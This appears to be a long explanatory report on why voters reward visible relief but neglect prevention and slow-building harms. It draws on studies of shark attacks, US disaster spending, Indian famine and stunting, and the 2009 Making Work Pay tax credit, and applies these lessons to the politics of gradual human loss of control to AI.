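Gelman thought that the first part of this reply misunderstood the test, and he seems right. If coastal counties often swing for reasons that nobody has identified, then one more swing is weak evidence for any particular reason, and critics do not have to explain it. Still, 0.32 is probably too high for this study. Achen and Bartels had adjusted for influences like party machines, but the placebo tests compared coastal and inland counties without doing so, and were therefore likely to find more accidental differences. The evidence is weaker than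 the original figure implied, but it is consistent with either a real effect or none.

### College football

College football is a purer test of blind punishment than shark attacks, because a lost game costs most fans no income and nobody blames the governor for it. In 2010, Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that when the local college team won shortly before an election, the incumbent's party gained 1.61 percentage points in the team's home county.

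In 2015, Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes reanalyzed the data and concluded that the apparent effect was probably due to chance. It was stronger in counties where people were less interested in college football, and they found no effect for professional football, which is more popular.

The dispute continued for years. *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), a reply to a later critique by Fowler and Montagnes, accepts that the evidence is weaker than earlier research suggested. But it argues that Fowler and Montagnes overstate the weakness, partly by running many tests instead of concentrating on those with the best theoretical basis. Gelman, in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), prefers to say that such effects are not large and predictable, rather than that they are zero. He argues that if football games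 and shark attacks both moved many votes predictably, we would need to explain why so many other irrelevant events did not.

### AI downturns and harms that nobody feels

Suppose AI puts many office workers out of work in the year before an election. Voters who punish blindly might remove the government whether it had encouraged the change, tried to slow it or been unable to affect it. Politicians already know that downturns lose votes, and the next government would not learn from the result which AI policies to avoid.

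Blindness also makes elections less accurate. The earlier voter, who has no favorite and faces a large gap between good and bad governments, removes 84 percent of bad incumbents and 16 percent of good ones. If outside shocks vary as much as ordinary luck and he makes no allowance for them, he removes 76 percent of bad incumbents and 24 percent of good ones, which is still better than chance.

A government would very probably lose votes in a downturn, since hundreds of studies have found that falling incomes hurt incumbents. It is less certain that voters would blame a government that could have done nothing about it. The shark and football studies do not settle this. Achen and Bartels have broader evidence that voters punished incumbents for droughts and wet spells most of the time across the twentieth century, though the size of the effect varied widely. But some of those voters may have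 been judging how well the government coped.

Blind retrospection is a reaction to bad times, so blind voters would be no quicker than informed ones to punish a loss of influence to AI that left incomes and public services intact. This point depends much less on the disputed studies. Both sides of the shark dispute also agree that an attack that does a community little harm and leads nobody to blame the president should not change the community's vote.

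Achen and Bartels found that voters do not always punish governments for severe suffering. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, yet they detected no effect on elections. Fowler and Hall objected that Achen and Bartels criticized voters both for reacting to sharks and for not reacting to influenza, so almost any result would count against the voters. Achen and Bartels answered that nobody had explicitly blamed the incumbents for the pandemic, and that pain rarely affects elections until politicians or organized groups make it a political issue. One pandemic is weak evidence for a general rule. But if they are right, people harmed by AI would not punish the government until someone blamed it, even if they could feel the harm.

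## Disaster relief and disaster preparedness in the United States: do voters reward prevention?

The disputes over sharks and influenza are about how voters react after a disaster. Governments can also prevent disasters, which leaves voters with nothing to react to. If a new levee holds back a river, no houses flood, the president has no damage to inspect, and residents may forget that the levee exists.

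### What relief and preparedness earned at the polls

The best-known study of this problem is Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which covers about 3,100 American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Federal accounts list spending by county and program, so they could separate relief, such as payments to farmers for crops lost in a drought, from preparedness, such as flood control works, firefighter training and hurricane planning. For each election they added up three years of each kind of spending per resident, and used logarithms so that a few counties with very high spending would not dominate the results. They then checked whether the president's party did better where spending rose, adjusting for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties and the national swing.

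Voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero, and even the top of its margin of error was less than a sixth of the gain from the same percentage increase in relief.

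Relief paid directly to individuals affected how people voted, but money for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Voters may be responding to the checks rather than to the relief effort as a whole. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward prevention money paid directly to them, such as a grant to raise a house above flood level.

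The result is harder to interpret because presidents do not hand out relief at random. For each extra percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won in a county at the previous election, the county received about 1.8 percent more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for that earlier vote, but if a county was already moving toward the party and also received extra relief, its voters would still appear to be rewarding the party for the relief.

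Federal spending favored relief over preparedness, as voters did. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent $5.00 per resident on relief and $1.41 on preparedness. Before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 and $0.53, excluding a large program of firefighting grants aimed mostly at terrorism. Votes were probably not the only reason. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that after big disasters, such as Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had focused on the government's failure to help victims.

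### What a dollar of preparedness saves

These findings matter mainly if preparedness is worth the money. Healy and Malhotra tested this by comparing the damage in each county during one four-year election cycle with preparedness spending there in the previous two cycles. Spending 1 percent more was associated with 0.105 percent less damage. Nationally, damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so an extra 1 percent of spending would have cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million in damage. That is a saving of about $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.

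Levees last longer than four years, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles. They assumed 4 percent annual interest, or 17 percent per cycle, and 6 percent annual wear, or 26 percent per cycle. The total value of a dollar is then

7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1)

or a little over $15.

This figure is rough, since the standard error of the 0.105 implies a range from about $3 to about $27. The calculation also assumes that preparedness reduces damage everywhere, but about two-thirds of the county records show no preparedness spending in a given cycle, and a 1 percent increase on zero is still zero. The true saving is probably lower for that reason, and new projects may save less than old ones if the government built the most urgent ones first. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, cites expert estimates of $4 to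 $15, and even $4 would be an excellent return on a policy that earned no votes.

### Success that nobody sees and benefits that nobody knows

A voter who receives a relief check knows what the government did for her, but she has to imagine the flood she would have had without a levee to give the government credit for building one. As in the hurricane model, she would learn whether the levee works only if a storm came.

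Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters rewarded larger prevention projects more than smaller ones, so size alone does not seem to make prevention visible. News coverage might make it visible, but they had no measure of coverage.

People may also know about a levee and still underestimate how much damage it prevents. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, examined this in a survey of 2,618 Americans. They described a river that floods once every ten years and a dam that would cut the damage by about $20 million. Some respondents read that the dam would cost $2 million, others $8 million or $14 million. Telling people what prevention costs or how well it works changed their support for it, and both effects were similar among Democrats and Republicans.

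People who had lived through disasters were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured experience by respondents' own reports or by disaster records for the places where they lived. People who expected to suffer a disaster were no more willing either, though patient people were. Bechtel and Mannino suggest that people who live through a flood may learn that floods are dangerous without learning that dams cost less than repairs.

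### Judging a whole term by its end

Recency weighting means giving the months before an election more weight than the rest of the term, so that voters undervalue what the government did three years ago. Impatience, by contrast, means undervaluing future benefits, such as next year's safety. Recency weighting is best documented for the economy. According to YouGov's *Why The Recent Economy Matters* (2012), voters respond mainly to growth in the six months before a presidential election.

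Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, looked for the same habit in three experiments with simple games. Participants received payments from an incumbent over a series of rounds and then chose whether to keep it. The researchers told them to count every round equally and paid them accordingly, but those who learned of the election only late in the game gave recent payments too much weight. Rhetoric that drew attention to recent payments had a similar effect. The result of a lottery unrelated to the incumbent also affected participants' choices, which supports Achen and Bartels's view that luck can sway voters, even if the shark attacks do not prove it.

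*Substituting the End for the Whole* (Healy and Lenz, 2014) found that people give recent events more weight without meaning to, rather than because they care more about them. Asked how they judged a president's economic record, people said that they counted all four years about equally, with only a little more weight on the later ones. But when participants saw graphs of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and rated how well it had done overall, they gave too much weight to the final year.

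Suppose one economy grows by 4, 3, 2 and 0 percent in successive years and another by 0, 0, 1 and 4 percent. The first grows far more over the term, but somebody who judges by the final year will prefer the second. When Healy and Lenz also gave participants the total growth for the term, they stopped giving the election year extra weight. *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz 2014) reports that Healy and Lenz ran more than two dozen such studies and concluded that voters want the total but rarely find it in the news, so they use recent growth instead without noticing the switch.

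Other research finds voters less shortsighted. In *More Misinformed than Myopic*, Hellwig and Marinova (2015) surveyed Americans before the 2012 election and found that respondents were no more accurate about the recent economy than about the longer record. The period respondents considered also had no consistent effect on whether they held the president to account. Hellwig and Marinova disagree with Healy and Lenz about how much weight voters give the last year, but both pairs attribute much of the problem to what voters know.

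Recency weighting does not explain the disaster results very well. Healy and Malhotra got similar estimates when they counted only the final year's spending, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term. Lenz's remedy would also be hard to apply to prevention. Statisticians can add up four years of income growth, but they can only estimate what prevented floods would have cost.

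### Distrust of the people who spend the money

Voters may understand that prevention is worthwhile and still refuse to reward it because they distrust the politician who proposes it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model politicians whose motives are hidden from voters. The voters in the model are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

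An invented example shows how suspicion can lead voters to punish prevention. Suppose that 80 percent of governors are honest, and that an honest governor proposes a huge flood program in one term out of ten, when the flood risk requires it. A crooked governor, whose friends own construction firms, proposes one in six terms out of ten. Voters can't judge the flood risk themselves. If they see a huge program, they should lower their confidence that the governor is honest from 80 to 40 percent, and if they see none, they should raise it to 90 percent. Since a challenger has an 80 percent chance of being honest, they will replace a governor who proposes a huge program and keep one who doesn't. Honest governors who foresee this will propose such programs even less often, which will make the next one look more suspicious.

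Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), in *Who Do You Trust?*, tested a related suspicion in an experimental game. Players acting as citizens could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, but only their leader knew the price, and the leader could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted the leader less and contributed less in versions where the leader profited if they paid too much, so their distrust depended on the rules and was not a general dislike of prevention.

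Waiting for a disaster can even be a reasonable way to find out whether a problem is serious. *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation* (2015) models a budget-setter whose generous funding would let officials with trivial problems keep the surplus. Tighter funding reduces that waste but allows some disasters to happen, each of which proves that the problem is real.

### Voters who say they want prevention

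Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Their data show what voters rewarded, which may differ from what voters wanted. Surveys that ask people directly produce very different results.

When Bechtel and Mannino asked respondents to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, the median respondent put 48 percent into preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor told respondents how much their state spent on each and how much damage past disasters had done there. On average, respondents wanted about six times as much spent on both.

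The most thorough of these studies is Gilens, Mendelberg and Short's *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), published in the April 2026 issue of the *Journal of Politics*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also wrote down their thoughts about disaster spending before the survey had mentioned prevention or relief, and 30 percent brought up prevention while 33 percent brought up relief.

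Gilens and colleagues also asked survey respondents about a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief. Respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, although a survey with no money at stake is a weaker test of distrust than a game played for money.

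Covid-19 may have exaggerated these answers. Support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points between the two surveys, compared with 3.0 points for relief, but most people still put prevention first in 2023.

Voters have sometimes approved spending on prevention too. Gilens and colleagues found eleven disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots in a similar period. Among eleven measures, that gap amounts to less than one measure, so prevention was about as popular as other proposals. That is still much more support than Healy and Malhotra's result would suggest.

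The two sets of findings are compatible because voters had different information in each. A ballot measure describes the project to voters, and the survey described what the governor had done. In a presidential election, voters have to find out about a flood project themselves and then weigh it against everything else the president did. The surveys are therefore strong evidence that Americans value prevention, but much weaker evidence that they will notice it.

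Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the spending is bipartisan, avoids waste, and comes with an explanation of the suffering it would prevent. That seems right, but a reward from voters is less certain, because officials who explain a levee still have to compete with other news for attention.

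One federal program suggests that voters can reward prevention. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in disaster preparation. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points in the counties with these communities relative to other counties. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the communities may have differed in other ways.

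Disasters draw voters' attention to prevention, but only briefly. In January 2005, experts warned that California's Central Valley faced catastrophic floods. California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded much of New Orleans, and the supporters' argument on the ballot cited Katrina. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but the drop is too large for the wording alone to explain.

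### AI safeguards that leave nothing to see

Suppose a law requires benefits offices to keep enough trained staff to decide claims without AI. If the law works, the offices in twenty years will look much as they do today, except that they will cost more. Taxpayers will see the added cost, which a rival candidate can promise to remove, but not what the offices would have become without the law.

The value of preventing gradual loss of control to AI is harder to show voters than the value of a levee. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because thousands of counties suffered disasters at different times, after different amounts of preparation. No comparable records exist for gradual loss of control, so nobody can tell voters that a dollar of safeguards saves $15. Bechtel and Mannino changed people's minds with facts about costs and effectiveness, but facts about effectiveness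 are mostly missing for AI.

Distrust could further reduce support for preventing harm from AI. Voters may suspect that a company that supports AI rules wants to burden smaller rivals, or that an official who warns about AI wants a larger budget. The game in *Who Do You Trust?* suggests that people would accept the cost of prevention more readily if those who assess the danger could not profit from exaggerating it.

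Payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI would be more like disaster relief than disaster preparedness, because the recipients would know they had received money. If voters rewarded these payments as they reward relief, a government could win more votes by compensating people for automation than by protecting their influence. The payments might be good policy, but they would not restore that influence once people had lost it.

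A dramatic AI accident would probably increase support for prevention, though perhaps of the wrong kind. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States invested heavily in airport security, which passengers can see. After an AI accident, politicians might likewise fund protection against a repeat and neglect the slow loss of human judgment in government offices.

Polls in which people favor AI safeguards are therefore weak evidence of whether a politician who adopts them will gain votes, because the pollster has just told respondents about the safeguard. Politicians could try to inform voters too, by putting safeguards to a direct vote or by making the work visible, as Project Impact did. For example, they could invite reporters to watch a ministry practice working without its AI systems.

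## Famine and chronic hunger in India: why democracies act on sudden harms and tolerate slow ones

India has avoided famine on the colonial scale since independence in 1947. For most of that time it has also had one of the highest rates of child undernourishment in the world. The same voters, parties and newspapers dealt with both problems, so India offers an unusually good comparison between a sudden harm and a slow one.

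### Sen's claim about famine

Amartya Sen, an economist who witnessed the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child, writes in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He mainly contrasts such countries with China, where nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961. The government kept its disastrous farm policies for three years, and there was no opposition party, free newspaper or contested election to force a change.

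Sen argues that famines are easy to prevent if a government tries. The victims are mostly poor people who have lost their incomes, so a public works program that pays wages lets them buy food. An elected government has to make this effort because opposition parties and newspapers will attack it if it doesn't.

India's history supports this argument less clearly than it first seems to. In the 1880s, British officials wrote famine codes that specified when to open relief works, and India had no major famine between 1908 and 1943. Evidently, railways and good administrative rules can prevent famine for decades without democracy. But in 1943 the Bengal government never invoked its code, and starving people had no way to force it to. Elections may therefore matter most when officials would rather ignore their own rules.

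### A harm without a date

*Hunger and Public Action* (Drèze and Sen, 1989) compares the death toll of the Chinese famine with India's ordinary death rate. In the mid-1980s about 12 in every 1,000 Indians died each year, compared with 7 in every 1,000 Chinese. At China's rate, India would have had 3.9 million fewer deaths a year. India therefore had about as many extra deaths every eight years as the famine had caused in China, while it had elected governments and a lively press.

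Famine deaths cluster in one place and one season, so reporters can count them and ask the responsible minister to explain. Stunting is much harder to report. A child is stunted if her height is more than two standard deviations below the World Health Organization's median for her age. Her parents can't tell this by looking at her, especially if most children in the village are also short. The causes, which include her mother's diet before the birth, repeated infections and years of poor food, often span more than one government.

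In 2002, a reporter for The Caravan's *Beyond the Bubble* saw a handful of starvation deaths bring quick state help to the Sahariya, a poor tribal community in central India. But the malnutrition that persisted in the same villages for years afterwards never became a news story.

Famine is also easier to stop than chronic hunger, as well as more visible. A few months of paid work can stop a famine, while chronic hunger depends on wages, food prices, health care and schooling, and no single program deals with all of these. A government that wanted to end both would probably end famine first even if voters watched both equally closely.

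Organized interests also hinder action against chronic hunger. In an essay published by India Together, Sen describes how India's food subsidy went largely into paying farmers high prices. The government's grain reserve rose from about 18 million tons in 1998 to more than 50 million, while about half of Indian children were undernourished. Large farmers lobbied for the high prices, and politicians defended the prices by pointing to poor farmers, who also benefited. But food became more expensive for the far larger number of poor people who bought it, including laborers and slum dwellers. The large farmers' concentrated interest prevailed over the diffuse interest of these buyers, even though the buyers were going hungry.

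### Newspapers and relief in sixteen states

The best statistical test of Sen's mechanism is Besley and Burgess's *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002). They studied how much the governments of sixteen large Indian states did when food production fell or floods destroyed crops between 1958 and 1992. They measured each government's response by the grain it distributed through public shops and its spending on disaster relief.

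State governments responded more to falls in food production where more people read newspapers. When production fell by 10 percent, a state at the 25th percentile of newspaper circulation distributed about 1 percent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3 percent more. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the relationship, which makes sense because they cover state politics and their readers vote in state elections. Governments also responded more where turnout was higher and the leading parties were more evenly matched, which Besley and Burgess used as measures of electoral accountability.

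High circulation might be a result of good government rather than a cause of it. A state that runs good schools, for example, will have more readers and perhaps better relief. Besley and Burgess therefore used an instrument, meaning something that affects circulation but should have no other effect on relief. They chose newspaper ownership in each state, such as how many papers belonged to private owners, associations or political parties. Circulation and relief were still related when they did this. The instrument is not perfect, since the politics that shape who owns newspapers may also shape how a state treats its poor, but the result is much stronger evidence than a comparison of India with China.

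The study covers governments' responses to sudden losses, so it does not show that newspapers reduce chronic hunger. Kerala had the highest newspaper circulation of these states and now has the lowest stunting rate of India's larger states, at 20.1 percent according to South First's *Kerala records lowest child stunting among major states*. But Kerala also has unusually high literacy and good public clinics, so newspapers may have contributed little to its low stunting rate.

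### Famines that elected governments failed to stop

Critics have found several cases that seem to contradict Sen. In 1966 drought ruined the harvest in Bihar, a poor state in eastern India. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, treats Bihar as a counterexample, drawing on Drèze's doubts about the official account that the government averted a disaster. The Congress party lost control of the state in the February 1967 election, and the new government declared a famine that April. Voters may have punished Congress for the hunger, but the party lost ground across northern India that year, so its defeat in Bihar is weak evidence that they did.

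Sen's supporters usually cite the drought in Maharashtra, in western India, as their main example. At the drought's worst, in 1973, relief works employed nearly five million people, and Drèze and Sen count the relief effort as a success. But Stephen Devereux's list of twentieth-century famines (2000) includes the drought, with about 130,000 deaths. If both are right, the relief effort prevented a catastrophe, but so many people still died that most people would call it a famine.

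Plümper and Neumayer (2009) argue in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that letting people starve can be politically rational even for an elected government, because relief loses votes too. People who are not hungry pay for it through higher taxes or food prices. Plümper and Neumayer expect famine deaths to be possible in democracies but lower than in autocracies, and lower still when famine affects a large share of the population. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*, they attributed the inaction in Bihar to the small size and low political weight of the affected group.

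Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government loses the votes of half the people affected by a famine if it ignores them, and the votes of 2 percent of everyone else if it pays for relief. Relief loses fewer votes than inaction once the famine affects more than about 4 percent of voters. Now suppose that 30 percent of voters have undernourished children, but only one in fifty of them would change their vote because of it. Ignoring them would lose the government 0.6 percent of the vote, while helping them would again lose it 2 percent of everyone else, or 1.4 percent of the vote. The government therefore does nothing, even though this group is more than seven times as large as the famine group needed to be, because so few of its members vote on the issue.

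There are more recent cases in Africa. Rubin (2008) finds in *The Malawi 2002 Famine* that Malawi had plural political institutions, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food. He blames the famine mainly on the weak government's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on. In *The Niger Famine*, Rubin also classes Niger's 2005 food crisis as a famine. Food production had not collapsed, but poor people could no longer afford food because its price had risen relative to what they had to sell. That August, Niger's elected president, Mamadou Tandja, told the BBC that his people looked well fed.

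Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* defends Sen by arguing that most African democracies are not yet consolidated. That may be true, but it makes his claim harder to test, because defenders can then treat a famine as proof that a country was not really democratic. Still, the famine in Malawi probably killed a few thousand people at most, while tens of millions died in China. These cases fit well with a weaker version of Sen's claim, that elections and a free press make mass starvation much less likely if the government is also able to act.

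Even deaths are not always recognized as a public harm. Dan Banik (2007), in *Starvation and India's Democracy*, studied Kalahandi, a district of Orissa in eastern India notorious for hunger. Newspapers reported starvation deaths there for years and national leaders visited, but officials replied that the victims had died of disease. Such denials are easy to make because hungry people usually die of infections that a well-fed person would survive. Despite the press coverage, the dispute over the cause of death let the government avoid most of the blame.

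### Stunting since the 1990s

Chronic hunger has declined in India, but slowly. The International Institute for Population Sciences' *National Family Health Survey (NFHS-6), 2023-24* (2026), which has the latest figures, covered about 679,000 households and found that 29.3 percent of children under five, or roughly 33 million, were stunted. The table combines the survey's provisional figures with earlier ones from the Ministry of Women and Child Development. It omits two surveys from the 1990s because they covered only younger children.

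| Survey | Stunted (short for their age) | Wasted (thin for their height) | Underweight for their age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 48.0% | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| 2015–16 | 38.4% | 21.0% | 35.8% |
| 2019–21 | 35.5% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| 2023–24 | 29.3% | 19.0% | 31.8% |

Stunting fell by about one percentage point a year over these eighteen years. That is a large improvement overall, but one year's progress would not make a headline, and neither would a year without progress. The share of wasted children has barely changed. Stunting also affects richer households. In the 2019–21 survey, 46.1 percent of children in the poorest fifth of households and 22.9 percent in the richest fifth were stunted, according to figures given to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament.

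Voters can learn about any of this only if somebody measures it, and the government decides when to measure. In *No bread, lots of beer* (April 2013), Drèze complained that India had carried out no full nutrition survey since 2005–06, although the prime minister had called undernutrition a "national shame". The newest survey's published fact sheets omit anemia and child mortality, according to The Wire's *Missing Indicators in NFHS-6 Shield Two Modi Govt Flagship Schemes From Scrutiny*, although other official sources cover mortality. Official figures also cover different groups of children and can disagree. In June 2025 the government's own tracking system put stunting at 37.07 percent of the children it measured, according to the Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Child Malnutrition* (2025). A minister who wants good news can choose the lower figure, whereas a government under attack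 over a famine has no such choice.

India may not be unusually bad among democracies at preventing slow harms. Michael Ross (2006), in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?*, studied child deaths in 168 countries between 1970 and 2000 and found that democracy did little or nothing to reduce them. Earlier studies had found a benefit partly because they left out dictatorships that published few statistics, some of which had low child mortality. Ross also found that democracies spent more on health and education, but the money seemed to benefit mostly people with middle and high incomes.

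Later studies were more favorable to democracy. John Gerring, Strom Thacker and Rodrigo Alfaro (2012) argued in *Democracy and Human Development* that a country's experience of democracy, built up over decades, is what matters, and found that more experience went with fewer infant deaths. Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) compared babies born to the same mothers before and after African countries became democratic. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 12 percent of its average level. There was no such fall where the dictator stayed in power by winning multiparty elections, which suggests that replacing the ruler mattered.

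Kudamatsu's comparison is the most convincing of these because children of the same mother share so much else. Democracy therefore probably does reduce some slow harms. But a 12 percent improvement is much smaller than the near disappearance of large famines, and the improvement may have come from better clinics without voters noticing the trend in deaths.

### How a slow harm became a scandal

In 2001 several Indian states suffered drought, and people starved while the government's warehouses overflowed with grain. Activists from the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, asked the Supreme Court to recognize a right to food. The contrast between starvation and full warehouses helped their case, because it showed official failure more simply than undernourishment alone ever had. Drèze calculated that the government's sacks of grain, laid in a row, would reach the moon and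 back, a comparison Sen liked to repeat.

That November the court turned the benefits of existing food programs into legal entitlements. It ordered state governments to serve every child in a public primary school a cooked lunch of at least 300 calories, on at least 200 days a year, and later appointed commissioners to check whether they did. The order did not make stunting visible, but parents could learn from their children whether lunch had been served that day, and they knew which school was responsible if it had not.

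Drèze (2004), in *Democracy and Right to Food*, warned that a right to food does not translate easily into definite entitlements and responsibilities. He thought lawsuits, democratic pressure and a change in what the public regarded as acceptable could all help. The campaign pursued all three. In the 2009 election the Congress party promised a food law, and in 2013 parliament passed the National Food Security Act. It entitled up to three-quarters of the rural population and half of the urban population to cheap grain, normally five kilograms per person each month.

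It is hard to say whether voters rewarded the law. The Congress party lost heavily in 2014, but corruption scandals and rising prices had hurt it badly. The next government did not dare to take the grain away and eventually made it free. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a five-year extension at an election rally in November 2023, and about 794 million people are now due to receive grain until 2029, according to The Wire's *India's Growth Story Has a Child Nutrition Problem*. Modi presumably expected the announcement to win votes. People know when they have received grain, as they do with disaster relief in the United States.

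Grain is only part of what a growing child needs, however. In 2023–24, just 15.3 percent of children aged 6 to 23 months had an adequate diet, meaning enough meals and variety. The campaign got politicians to compete over chronic hunger by tying it to grain rations and school lunches. They have competed much less over things that are harder to hand out.

### Is gradual loss of control more like famine or stunting?

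Some effects of handing decisions to AI would be as sudden as a famine. If an AI-run benefits system failed and left thousands of families without money for a month, reporters could find the families and establish when the failure began, and a minister would have to answer for it. Democracies would probably act quickly, if only by buying a more reliable system.

The gradual loss of control looks much more like stunting than famine. No one dies of it on a particular day, it builds up under several governments, and people who have lost influence see that their neighbors have lost just as much. It may also affect nearly everyone. Plümper and Neumayer's argument suggests that harm to so many people would push governments to act, but only if the people affected cared enough to change their votes. A citizen with a slightly smaller say in government has far less reason to do so than one who is starving.

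Loss of control would in some ways be harder to deal with than stunting. Doctors can compare a child's height with a growth chart, but nobody has an equivalent standard for how much of a ministry's work humans should decide. One could count how often officials reject an AI system's recommendations, but they might reject few either because the advice is excellent or because nobody checks it. Stunting does terrible harm, but a government that is slow to improve children's diets can still protect those not yet born. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people who lost control to AI would have no such second chance.

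The school lunch order suggests a partial remedy. A law could entitle anyone refused a benefit or permit to a meeting within thirty days with a named official who must explain the refusal and can reverse it. The citizen, her lawyer and her local newspaper would know if the meeting never took place. The weakness would be the same as with the grain, since officials could hold every meeting on time and just read out the AI system's reasons.

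## The 2009 American tax cut that few people noticed: tracing effects to policy

Families in India know when they have received free grain. In 2009 and 2010, a US tax cut gave more than 100 million taxpayers about $116 billion, but few of them knew they had received it.

The tax cut was the Making Work Pay credit, part of the stimulus law that Congress passed in early 2009. Workers could take 6.2 percent of their earnings off their income tax, up to $400 a year for a single person and $800 for a married couple, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withholding of Income Taxes and the Making Work Pay Tax Credit* (2013). The credit shrank for single people with incomes above $75,000 and couples above $150,000. It still reached 95 percent of working families, as White House economic adviser Jared Bernstein wrote in *Tax Cut Facts* (2010).

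### An extra $44 a month

The government delivered the 2009 tax cut by telling employers to withhold less income tax from each paycheck, starting by April, rather than mailing people checks as it had in 2008. Take-home pay rose by about $44 a month for a single worker and $67 for a married one. For someone earning $40,000 a year, $44 was 1.3 percent of monthly pay before tax, so losing a few hours of overtime could easily hide it.

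According to The Tech's *The $116 billion income tax cut that Obama gets no credit for* (2010), a reprinted New York Times story, officials had seen evidence that people tended to save the earlier checks, and they thought people would be more likely to spend a small, regular sum that they might not even notice. President Barack Obama told the reporter that this had been the right choice economically, "but politically it meant that nobody knew that they were getting a tax cut". This explanation may be partly hindsight, since Sahm, Shapiro and Slemrod (2012), in *Check in the Mail or More in the Paycheck*, could find no official discussion from that time about how the method of payment would affect spending.

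Lowering withholding instead of sending checks doesn't seem to have increased spending either. In Sahm and colleagues' surveys, 13 percent of recipients said the lower withholding would lead them mostly to spend more, compared with 25 percent for the 2008 checks. The worsening recession probably doesn't explain the gap, because 30 percent of retirees who received a single payment in spring 2009 said they would mostly spend it. But people may not know what they do with money they haven't noticed, and many hadn't noticed this money. In May and July 2009, only 38 percent of recipients said their employer, or their spouse's, had already reduced withholding.

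New York Times/CBS News (2010) polled 1,084 people that February and asked whether the Obama administration had so far increased taxes for most Americans, decreased them or kept them the same. Only 12 percent said it had decreased them, while 53 percent said it had kept them the same and 24 percent said it had increased them. Since the question was about most Americans, some respondents may have noticed their own tax cut and still answered wrongly. By September, fewer than one in ten knew that most people's taxes had gone down, and a third thought taxes had gone up.

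Small payments can explain why half the public saw no change, but not why so many people saw an increase. Bernstein pointed out that some states had raised their own taxes. Plain Blog About Politics' *The Phantom Tax Cut* (2010) seems to offer a better explanation, that Republican politicians and conservative talk show hosts kept telling people that Obama was raising taxes. Among supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, 44 percent thought taxes had gone up and 2 percent thought they had gone down, according to CBS News' *Poll Reveals Most Americans Don't Know They Got a Tax Cut*. These people may have distrusted Obama enough to assume this without hearing it on talk radio. Either way, many voters didn't notice that the government had cut their taxes, and others blamed the president for an increase he hadn't made.

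### Arnold's chain from an effect to a politician

In 1990, the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters reward or punish a politician for a policy's effects only if they perceive an effect, recognize that a government action caused it, and see what a particular politician or party contributed to that action, for example by voting for it. He called the ease of making the last two connections traceability. Hamel (2024), in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, gives Arnold's examples of effects that people notice, such as losing a job or paying a new tax. People would probably miss a policy that made bread a few cents cheaper.

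Making Work Pay was weak at the first step of this chain, because few people noticed the tax credit. At a Republican rally in North Carolina in 2010, a man told a New York Times reporter that his federal taxes had gone up. When the reporter reminded him of the credit, he remembered it and said it had been too subtle to notice.

People who did notice the money still had to connect it to the government. It came in a paycheck from their employer, and the government sent no letter to explain it, though it had sent at least two about the 2008 checks. In July 2009, 61 percent of recipients said they knew about the credit, but fewer than half of those thought their withholding had already fallen.

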